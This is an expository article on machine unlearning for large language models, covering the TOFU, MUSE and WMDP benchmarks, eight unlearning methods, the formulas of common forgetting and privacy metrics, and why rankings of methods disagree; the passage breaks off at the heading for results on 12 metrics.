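# Agreement among Machine Unlearning Metrics and the Stability of Method Rankings

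## Machine unlearning and how rankings of methods are compared

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch or damaging its other abilities. Most current work concerns large language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

One reason for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the laws that directly motivate unlearning. Copyright is another reason. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles in training. A third reason is safety, which doesn't depend on anyone asking for their data to be removed. A model may have learned information that would help someone build a biological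 weapon or break into a network. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such help, but users find ways around refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the knowledge is safer even when its refusals fail.

The obvious way to remove data from a model is to delete the data and retrain. Early research tried to reduce the computation this takes. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the sub-models that saw the data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes impractical for modern language models, which have usually finished training by the time anyone requests a deletion. Full retraining also takes too much computation. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point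 out that outside auditors could not retrain the models either, because they have no access to proprietary training data. Nearly all methods are therefore approximate: they adjust the finished model to try to bring it close to what retraining would have produced.

Some vocabulary makes "close" precise. The forget set is the data or knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set is the data whose effect on the model should stay. The original model is the model before unlearning, with the forget-set knowledge still in it. The retain model is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. If $p^*$ stands for the retain model's distribution of outputs, Ren and colleagues define the task as finding

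$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions that a given method can reach and $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions. Nobody can compute that distance over every possible prompt, and for many models $p^*$ does not exist. Researchers therefore measure a few symptoms of it, on benchmarks.

### Three benchmarks

TOFU is the most controlled of the three benchmarks that recur in this literature. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors are fictional, no model saw them in pretraining, the initial training on web text, and a model learns about them through finetuning, a short further round of training. Finetuning raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1.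 An unlearning method must then remove the model's knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%) and keep the rest. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces TOFU's invented biographies with real text, using BBC news articles for one task and the Harry Potter books for another. The news forget set alone holds about 0.8 million tokens, against 0.15 million for TOFU. Each task starts from a base model that had not seen the text. The news task uses Llama-2 7B, which was released before the articles appeared, and the books task uses ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data does not contain the books.

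WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Its 3,668 four-choice questions, written by experts, cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and test knowledge close to, but short of, what an attacker would need. Li and colleagues applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity because they doubted that removing chemistry knowledge would justify the loss of general ability. Unlearning methods use a corpus of related texts (biology papers from PubMed and passages from GitHub) and must generalize from it to the held-out questions. However, *SHRED* (2026) finds that many of the questions rest on knowledge from outside the corpus.

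TOFU and MUSE use finetuning to teach a model the knowledge it will later unlearn, so a retain model requires only one more finetuning run, from the same base model but without the forget set. WMDP targets knowledge that ordinary released models learned in pretraining. A retain model for WMDP would require pretraining from scratch on a corpus with every relevant text removed. Without one, the usual target is 25% accuracy, the score of random guessing.

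### The methods under comparison

Most methods minimize a loss with two parts,

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The crudest forget term is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards so that the forget-set text becomes less and less probable. Nothing in it marks a stopping point. Eight refinements and alternatives come up again and again, and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, implement all of them in one code library:

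- GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as the gap grows.
- SimNPO drops the original model from that comparison and uses the answer's average log-probability per token.
- IdkNLL trains the model in the ordinary way to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions.
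- IdkDPO trains on pairs of answers, with "I don't know" as the preferred one and the true answer as the rejected one.
- AltPO also trains on pairs, but the preferred answer is a plausible false one that the model itself generated.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) drives the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds its activations on other text near their old values.
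- UNDIAL lowers the original model's score for each forget-set token and trains the model to reproduce the adjusted output.

These eight methods are not fully independent, because four of them (NPO, SimNPO, IdkDPO and AltPO) derive from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers.

### Memorization, privacy and utility

Dorna and colleagues sort the scores in use into three groups. Memorization scores measure how much of the forget set a model still reveals, such as by completing a passage word for word or answering a question about it. Privacy scores measure whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. The usual test is membership inference, which relies on models tending to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to comparable new text. Utility scores measure how well the model still performs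 on everything else.

The benchmarks cover these unevenly. Two of MUSE's six criteria concern memorization, one privacy and one utility. The other two track how performance changes as the forget set grows or as deletion requests arrive one after another. TOFU reports a model utility score and a "forget quality" score. Dorna and colleagues class forget quality under privacy because it is a statistical comparison with the retain model. WMDP pairs accuracy on its own questions with two tests of general ability, MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and MT-Bench (conversation), but has no privacy score.

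A method can come first on one of these metrics and last on another. On the MUSE news task, Lee and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent reduced memorization to zero, tied for the lowest of their eight methods. It also came closest of the eight to the retain model on privacy. But the model had stopped producing anything useful, so its utility was also zero, tied for worst. The retain model, which never saw the articles, scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about them, so zero memorization was not the right target.

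### Why the order matters

Papers on unlearning mostly support a new method by ranking it against earlier ones. Li and colleagues called RMU state of the art after comparing it with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and lowered the MMLU score by one point. The other three methods lowered MMLU by between 7 and 17 points and reduced biology accuracy less. Such rankings determine which method the next paper must beat and which one a developer with a deletion request is likely to try.

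The answer to whether the field has advanced also depends on which benchmark was used to compare methods. When Dorna and colleagues began, RMU had been tested only on WMDP, and UNDIAL on none of the three benchmarks. Their own comparison on TOFU ranked SimNPO first, but they warned that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings. If the ranking changes with the score used, the conclusion about progress changes too.

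### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Two statistics summarize how similarly a pair of metrics orders the same methods. Both run from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho works from ranks. Rank the $n$ methods under each metric, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

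Kendall's tau works from pairs. Take every pair of methods, let $C$ be the number of pairs that both metrics put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders, and compute

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is the easier one to interpret, since $(1-\tau)/2$ is simply the share of pairs that come out reversed. Rho squares the differences in rank, so one method that moves a long way weighs heavily. (Both formulas assume no ties. With ties, the standard fix for rho is to give tied methods their average rank and take the ordinary correlation of the ranks.)

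The table below shows the memorization and privacy scores that Dorna and colleagues report on TOFU for five of the eight methods. Higher is better for both scores. A higher memorization score means more forgetting, and a higher privacy score means the model is closer to the retain model under membership inference.

| Method | Memorization score | Privacy score | Memorization rank | Privacy rank | $d^2$ |
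|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so $\rho = 1 - 132/120 = -0.1$. Of the ten pairs, five keep their order and five reverse, so $\tau = 0$. On this evidence, the two scores appear unrelated.

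Without GradDiff, which is responsible for four of the five reversals, rho over the remaining four methods is 0.8 and tau is 0.67, which looks like good agreement. Keeping GradDiff and adding the three methods missing from the table, AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO, gives a rho of −0.76 over all eight. These three methods forget a good deal but score 0.06 on privacy. Changing only the list of methods, with the same study and the same two scores, therefore moves the correlation from strongly positive to strongly negative.

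Chance alone can also do a lot with so few methods. Suppose two metrics are unrelated, so that every ordering of five methods under the second is equally likely. There are 120 orderings. One matches the first metric exactly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a rho of 0.9. So a rho of 0.9 or more turns up by luck 5 times in 120, and a result at least that strong in either direction 10 times in 120, or about 8%. That misses the customary 5% threshold. The same counting for larger numbers of methods gives the smallest correlation that passes:

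| Methods | Possible orderings | Smallest rho that passes | Smallest tau that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

With five methods, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal rules out chance. Eight methods are only slightly better. A rho of 0.6 over eight methods has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.9, which is compatible with both no relation and near-perfect agreement. These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat the methods as independent draws, and half of the eight are related.

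One way to get more data points is to score many checkpoints, which are saved unlearned models, each produced by one method with one set of settings. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models for this kind of work. Scoring more checkpoints reduces sampling error but somewhat changes the question. Checkpoints of a single method probably differ mostly in how strongly unlearning was applied, and two metrics could both track that strength yet rank the methods differently.

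Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about which method is best. If two rankings of eight methods differ only in the order of the top two, Spearman's rho is 0.98 and Kendall's tau is 0.93, yet each ranking identifies a different method as the state of the art.

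## What each metric computes and where the definitions force disagreement

Two metrics can rank the same checkpoints differently because one of them is inaccurate or because they reward different things. More questions or a better judge may fix the inaccuracy, but disagreement that comes from rewarding different things would remain even if both scores were perfectly accurate. Readers need the metrics' formulas to tell these causes apart.

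In these formulas, $x$ is a question (or the opening of a passage) and $y$ is the correct answer (or continuation). The length of $y$ in tokens is $|y|$, its $i$-th token is $y_i$, and the tokens before that are $y_{<i}$. The probabilities the model assigns are $p$, and $f$ is the text it generates by always taking the most probable next token.

### Scores on a single answer

Exact memorization (EM) is the share of answer tokens that the model would guess correctly if it always had the correct text up to that point:

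$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_v p(v \mid x, y_{<i}) = y_i\}$$

A model's score here depends on grammar and stock phrasing as well as knowledge. For example, a model that has never seen an author's biography can still predict that "in" follows "She was born".

Extraction strength (ES) measures how much of the answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

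$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : f(x, y_{\le k}) = y_{>k}\}$$

ES is 1 if the model reproduces the target text without being given any of it, and 0 if the model gets the last token wrong even when given every token before it. A late mistake therefore lowers ES much more than an early one, whereas either mistake lowers EM by the same amount.

Answer probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

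$$P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|} = \Big(\prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

The exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Perplexity, in its usual per-token form, is the reciprocal of this length-normalized probability, so on any single answer both metrics rank models in the same order from most to least knowledge of that answer.

ROUGE-L looks only at the text that the model generates. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest run of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

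$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(f(x), y)}{|y|}$$

TOFU uses ROUGE recall. VerbMem, MUSE's test of word-for-word memorization, uses ROUGE F1, which also penalizes extra words. A rambling answer that contains the right words can therefore score high on recall but lower on F1. MUSE's second memorization score, KnowMem, uses ROUGE to score answers to questions about the forget set.

### The truth ratio has several formulas

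Finetuning teaches a model one particular phrasing of each answer, and that phrasing may have an inflated probability. Maini and colleagues therefore test a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of the true answer and compare it with five wrong answers $\hat{y}_j$ built on the same template:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j} P(\hat{y}_j \mid x)^{1/|\hat{y}_j|}}{P(\tilde{y} \mid x)^{1/|\tilde{y}|}}$$

An $R$ near 0 means that the model strongly prefers the truth. At 1 it has no preference, and above 1 it prefers the falsehoods. Dorna and colleagues use a different form in OpenUnlearning, where $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ is the probability of a wrong answer:

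$$T = \frac{p(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{p(\tilde{y} \mid x) + p(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

With the same inputs, $T = 1/(1+R)$, so as $R$ rises, $T$ falls from 1 (strong preference for the truth) through 0.5 (no preference) towards 0.

The two versions carry the same information on a single question, but their averages over several questions can rank checkpoints differently. Suppose checkpoint A has $R$ values of 0.1 and 1.9 on two questions, and checkpoint B has 0.9 on both. The average $R$ is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so A seems to have forgotten more, but the average $T$ is 0.63 for A and 0.53 for B, so by that measure B does.

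The truth ratio has further variants, so two papers that report it may not have measured the same thing. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes a geometric mean over the wrong answers, where TOFU takes an arithmetic one. The two means differ most when one wrong answer is far more probable than the rest. If the wrong answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the true answer has a probability of 0.05, the arithmetic formula gives $R = 2.2$, which indicates a preference for the wrong answers. The geometric formula gives 0.44, which indicates a preference for the true one. Dorna and colleagues also describe a symmetric version, the smaller of $R$ and $1/R$, and attribute it to TOFU. It peaks at $R = 1$, when the model has no preference, and gives the same value for $R = 0.5$ and $R = 2$.

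### Scores that need other text or another model

Membership inference starts from a statistic for each text. The simplest is the model's loss. A common refinement, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the text's least probable tokens:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $E$ holds the K% of tokens that the model found least likely. A higher $s$ points to training data. The attack then compares the forget set with a holdout set of similar text that the model never saw. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a random forget-set text looks more like training data than a random holdout text does. At 0.5 the attacker is guessing.

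MUSE's PrivLeak compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retain model's:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}$$

The correction is needed because the forget and holdout texts may differ slightly anyway, in which case even a perfect result would not have an AUC of exactly 0.5. MUSE's AUC is also reversed, so a value near 0 means the attack succeeds almost completely. On the news task, Lee and colleagues report an AUC near 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retain model. PrivLeak on this task can range from −100% (nothing unlearned) to about +113% (the opposite extreme), and the target is zero.

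TOFU's forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retain model through the truth ratio $R$ of every forget-set question. Let $F_U(r)$ and $F_R(r)$ be the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$ under the unlearned and the retain model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between these two curves,

$$D = \sup_r |F_U(r) - F_R(r)|$$

and forget quality is the test's p-value. For $n$ questions, Maini and colleagues' formula for the critical value rearranges to roughly $p = 2e^{-nD^2}$ (capped at 1). A high p-value means that the test cannot tell the two models apart.

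Because $n$ appears in the exponent, forget quality values from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of 0.40 on TOFU's 1% task, which has 40 questions, and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ on the 10% task, which has 400. The original model, with nothing removed, gets about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the 1% task and $10^{-19}$ on the 10% task.

### Multiple-choice accuracy and model utility

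On a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Accuracy over $N$ questions is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_{c} p(c \mid x_j) = c_j^*\}$$

where $c_j^*$ is the correct option. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model may guess correctly, which inflates the score, but also that a forced choice prevents it from dodging the question with irrelevant text. Accuracy on its own cannot separate ignorance from collapse. If the correct letters are evenly spread over four options, a broken model that always answers "A" gets the same 25% as a model that does not know.

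TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores:

$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{j=1}^{9} 1/s_j}$$

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which are answer probability, ROUGE-L recall and truth ratio on each of three question sets (the retain set, real authors and world facts). The truth ratio is entered as $\max(0, 1-R)$ so that higher is better. For real authors and world facts, the probability score is the correct answer's probability divided by the total for all the options. One low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. With eight scores at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and model utility is 0.48.

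### Less knowledge, or closeness to the retain model

Papers interpret forgetting metrics by one of two rules. Under a less-is-better rule, a model that shows less forget-set knowledge is always better. Papers usually interpret EM, ES, answer probability and ROUGE this way. For example, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han et al., 2024) calls for a small ES on the forget set and sets no lower limit. Under a closeness rule, the best model is the one most like the retain model. Forget quality and PrivLeak have this rule built in.

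Let $m$ be any score that rises with knowledge, and let $m_r$ be the retain model's value. The less-is-better rule prefers the lower $m$, and the closeness rule prefers the smaller $|m - m_r|$. What happens to a pair of checkpoints depends on where they lie:

- If both lie above $m_r$, the lower one is also the closer one, so the rules agree.
- If both lie below $m_r$, the lower one is further away, so the rules disagree.
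- If they lie on opposite sides, the less-is-better rule always picks the lower one, and the closeness rule picks whichever is nearer.

A checkpoint that scores below the retain model's score, $m_r$, is over-unlearned on that metric. The less-is-better rule ranks it above the retain model, while the closeness rule ranks it below. Even with no measurement error, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 1 for a set of checkpoints that all score above $m_r$ and −1 for a set that all score below it.

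Over-unlearning is usually counted as a failure because it can compromise privacy. Lee and colleagues explain that membership inference can reveal that a deleted text was once in the training data if the model's loss on that text remains suspiciously low or becomes abnormally high. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, also holds that the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from the retrained one, and that it is not enough for the model to stop producing the forget-set content.

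The main argument against comparing with a retrained model is practical. Wang and colleagues leave out metrics that depend on one because they are difficult to compute, and *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) excludes them from its experiments as impractical. For a similar reason, Qiu and colleagues define the goal without reference to a retrained model, as no longer memorizing the forget set while preserving everything else. Less-is-better can also be defended in principle when the target is dangerous knowledge. If a retrained model could still work out how to make a weapon, an unlearned model that matched it could too.

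Closeness has a further cost, since it ties the verdict to one particular reference. Maini and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, before any finetuning on TOFU, with the retain model for the 10% task. The untouched model had never seen the forget set, yet its forget quality was only 0.003, below the customary 0.05 threshold. (It had not seen the retain set either, which probably explains the difference.)

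The same statistic can be scored under different rules. PrivLeak applies the closeness rule to membership inference. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats a lower inferred probability of membership as always better, and also reports forget quality. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise treats a higher loss on the forget set as better. A checkpoint that MUSE would penalize for over-unlearning could therefore rank first in both papers' comparisons.

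### A ten-token example

Suppose the correct answer to a question about an invented author is "She was born in Lisbon and writes mostly in Portuguese", and each word is one token. The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities that four models assign to each correct token, given the correct text before it. An asterisk marks the model's top guess.

| Model | She | was | born | in | Lisbon | and | writes | mostly | in | Portuguese |
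|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* | 0.98* |
| Mildly unlearned | 0.9* | 0.9* | 0.9* | 0.9* | 0.2 | 0.8* | 0.8* | 0.6* | 0.9* | 0.9* |
| Retain | 0.9* | 0.8* | 0.8* | 0.9* | 0.01 | 0.6* | 0.5* | 0.1 | 0.9* | 0.8* |
| Over-unlearned | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4* | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4* | 0.0001 |

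The retain model can predict the usual form of such biographies, and it can infer "Portuguese" when given "Lisbon". When it generates freely, it produces "She was born in Madrid and writes novels in Spanish". The mildly unlearned model generates the correct answer with "Porto" in place of "Lisbon". The over-unlearned model has collapsed and repeats "in" ten times.

For the retain model, eight of the ten top guesses are correct, so EM is 0.8. Its last wrong guess is the eighth token, so it needs the first eight tokens supplied before it can finish correctly, and ES is 0.2. Its generated answer shares seven words, in order, with the correct one, so ROUGE-L recall is 0.7. The geometric mean of its ten probabilities is 0.40. For the truth ratio, suppose $R$ is 0.2 for the original model, 0.6 for the mildly unlearned one, 0.9 for the retain model and 2.0 for the over-unlearned one. The last row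 of the next table shows Min-K% Prob with K set to 20, which is the average log-probability of the two least likely tokens.

| Metric | Original | Mild | Retain | Over | Order by closeness to the retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | retain, mild, original, over |
| ES | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | retain, over, mild, original |
| Answer probability | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.01 | retain, mild, over, original |
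| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | retain, mild, original, over |
| Truth ratio ($T$) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.33 | retain, mild, over, original |
| Min-20% Prob | −0.02 | −1.1 | −3.5 | −9.2 | retain, mild, original, over |

Under the less-is-better rule, all six metrics rank the models in the same order, from best to worst: over-unlearned, retain, mild, original. This agreement is not evidence that the order is right, because it places the over-unlearned model, which can only output "in", above the retain model, which unlearning is supposed to imitate.

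The closeness rule ranks the retain model first by construction, but the metrics disagree about the other models. Five of the six rank the mild checkpoint above the over-unlearned one, and three of those five also rank the original model, with nothing removed, above the over-unlearned one. ES ranks the over-unlearned checkpoint above the mild one because the retain model already scores near the bottom of the scale, which leaves an over-unlearned model little room to fall further. For EM, Kendall's tau between the less-is-better order and the closeness order is 0, even though both orders rank the same models using the same measured values.

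The last row also shows how over-unlearning can reveal which data was unlearned. If the over-unlearned model still scored comparable unseen answers at around −3.5, a score of −9.2 would stand out even more than the original model's −0.02.

### The same pattern in published results

Dorna and colleagues' comparison on TOFU uses the less-is-better rule for the memorization score and the closeness rule for the privacy score. The table below adds the other three methods and the retain model to the five methods already shown, and sorts them all by how much they forgot.

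| Model | Memorization score (higher = more forgetting) | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 |

Privacy rises as methods approach the retain model and never rises once they pass it. The two columns come from different statistics, so the algebra doesn't guarantee this pattern. The pattern is therefore decent evidence that the choice of rule explains most of the conflict. The correlation between the two scores is −0.76 largely because six of the eight methods went past the retain model. If the same methods had stopped earlier, the two scores might well have agreed.

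A checkpoint can also be over-unlearned on one metric and under-unlearned on another. On MUSE's news task, Lee and colleagues tested NPO with an added term for ordinary training on the retain set. VerbMem was 1.2, far below the retain model's 20.8, and PrivLeak was +105.8, close to the maximum. But KnowMem was 54.6, well above the retain model's 33.1. The model had stopped reciting the articles but could still answer many questions about them. Adjusting the strength of unlearning would not obviously fix both problems.

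### Which metrics papers report

The survey by Qiu and colleagues covers more than 180 papers and lists which of them use each memorization metric. The following totals count the entries for each metric.

| Metric | Papers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 47 |
| Truth ratio | 19 |
| Verbatim match (including ES) | 17 |
| Token probability or perplexity | 16 |
| Judgement by another language model | 14 |
| BLEU (another word-overlap score) | 11 |
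| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 10 |

Many papers appear in more than one row. Multiple-choice accuracy has no row, but 17 papers use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 31 for TOFU and 10 for MUSE. The survey cites only four papers for membership inference, which is probably an undercount because MUSE includes a membership inference metric, PrivLeak, as standard. The survey considers membership inference attacks unsuitable for language models because they typically require training many extra models, although Min-K% Prob, the attack in MUSE, does not.

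Regardless of the exact figures, one metric is by far the most common, and papers normally treat lower values of it as better. The closeness rule clearly appears only in the membership-inference papers and in the truth-ratio papers that also compute forget quality. More recent work sometimes combines the two rules. For example, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports forget quality and PrivLeak alongside model utility and the forget set's truth ratio.

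### Disagreement from noise and error

Ranking the same checkpoints twice, once by score and once by the score's distance from the retain model's score, shows how much of a disagreement comes from the choice of rule. Both rankings use the same measurements, so any difference between them must come from the rule. This test requires a retain model.

Other disagreements arise because a metric fails to measure what it is supposed to. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from TOFU with low scores, which are accurate in the first and misleading in the second. After gradient ascent, a model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and scored 0 on answer probability and ROUGE-L. The output does contain no knowledge, but the zeros count as a success only because lower scores are treated as better. After NPO, the model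 was asked which language an author writes in and correctly replied, "She mainly writes in English". ROUGE-L nevertheless fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and answer probability from 0.98 to 0.06, because the wording had changed. A judge that understood the sentence would have detected that the model still gave the correct answer.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L can err in both directions and recommends using a language model as judge instead. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality changes substantially depending on whether the reference is the original answer or a paraphrase. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob, which PrivLeak relies on, can vary widely from one random sample of texts to another. Multiple-choice accuracy also has sampling error. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a standard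 error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference between checkpoints at 25% and 27% may be due to sampling error alone.

MUSE's results table for the news task mislabels one method's PrivLeak of +109.6 as under-unlearning. By the benchmark's definition, this score indicates severe over-unlearning.

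## Testing metrics on models whose knowledge is known

A metric is wrong when it gives a low score to a model that still knows an answer, or a high score to a model that never learned it. Researchers can catch such errors only if they already know what the model knows. Dorna and colleagues therefore trained one group of models on a set of facts, withheld those facts from another group, and checked how well 12 metrics distinguished the two groups. They also checked whether each metric's scores for unlearned models held up after the models were quantized or briefly retrained. Researchers call this a meta-evaluation because it tests the metrics instead of the unlearning methods. Two teams repeated the study in 2026, one with a different formula and more metrics, the other with models that handle images as well as text.

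### Sixty models with known training data

All the models start from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about one billion weights. Thirty models learned the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set (the positive pool), and 30 did not (the negative pool).

A metric could separate the pools for the wrong reason, for instance by picking up the question-and-answer format. To make that harder, Dorna and colleagues used three kinds of training data in each pool:

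| Pool | Training data |
|---|---|
| Positive | All of TOFU |
| Positive | TOFU, with the forget-set answers paraphrased |
| Positive | TOFU, with the forget set rewritten as Wikipedia-style biographies |
| Negative | TOFU without the forget set |
| Negative | The same, plus the forget-set questions with wrong answers |
| Negative | The same, plus biographies of unrelated celebrities |

They trained on each dataset at five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and saved the model after 5 and after 10 epochs, or passes through the data. With six datasets, this makes 60 models. The models trained on wrong answers are probably the hardest negatives, because their training data included the authors' names, the questions and the style of the answers, and lacked only the correct facts.

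Faithfulness is the AUC for separating the two pools. If $A$ is a random model from the positive pool, $B$ a random model from the negative pool, and $m$ the metric, oriented so that higher means more knowledge, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \Pr\big(m(A) > m(B)\big)$$

with ties counting as half. There are 900 such pairs. ROUGE's faithfulness of 0.79 means that it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. (Membership inference metrics involve two different AUCs. The metric's value for one model is the attacker's AUC over texts, and its faithfulness is an AUC over models.)

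For each metric, Dorna and colleagues also found the cut-off score that best sorted the 60 models into their pools. They treated any unlearned checkpoint that scored below the cut-off as successfully unlearned according to that metric.

### Quantization and relearning

None of the 60 models went through unlearning, so faithfulness alone doesn't show whether a metric can detect knowledge that unlearning has merely suppressed. The robustness tests use roughly 400 checkpoints from the eight methods in the OpenUnlearning comparison. Nobody knows for certain what knowledge these checkpoints still contain, so it is inferred from how a metric's score changes when the model is altered.

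The first alteration is quantization to 4 bits per weight. Quantization adds no knowledge, so if a metric shows more knowledge afterwards, its earlier low score was misleading. With $m$ as the score before and $m'$ as the score after, the robustness score is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right)$$

A metric that rises from 0.05 to 0.10 gets 0.5, and one that stays level or falls gets 1.

The formula printed in Dorna and colleagues' paper appears to be inverted. They define $m^a$ as the score before an intervention, $m^b$ as the score after it, and the ratio as $m^b/m^a$. Read literally, this gives a full score to a metric that doubles after quantization and penalizes one that falls, the reverse of their stated aim. Their plots also shade the region where scores rise as unreliable. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, restate the ratio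 as before divided by after, as above. The error is probably in the sentence that defines the letters, because the printed formula matches the text's description if $a$ stands for "after" and $b$ for "before".

The second alteration is relearning: one epoch of training on the whole forget set. This does add knowledge, so any model's score should rise. The test compares the rise with that of the retain model, which is seeing the facts for the first time:

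$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \Delta = m' - m$$

Suppose extraction strength goes from 0.1 to 0.3 in the retain model and from 0.1 to 0.5 in an unlearned one. The rises are 0.2 and 0.4, so $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model recovered twice as much from the same training, which suggests that the facts were partly there all along and that the metric had missed them. (The confusion over letters doesn't affect $R$, because swapping before and after changes the sign of both differences.)

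Dorna and colleagues exclude two kinds of checkpoints when testing a metric's robustness. They drop those that lost more than 20% of the original model's utility, since nobody would deploy them. They also drop those that the metric does not classify as unlearned, since these cannot be false reports of success. Because of this second filter, each metric is tested on its own set of checkpoints, and two metrics' robustness scores may differ partly for that reason.

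For quantization, Dorna and colleagues further restrict the test to checkpoints unlearned at the lowest learning rate, $10^{-5}$, because quantization restores the most knowledge in those. Unlearning at a low rate changes the weights only slightly, and rounding to 4 bits can undo small changes. They also tried reading answers from the model's eleventh layer (of 16), but left that test out because nearly every metric scored 0.99 or 1 on it.

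### Results for 12 metrics

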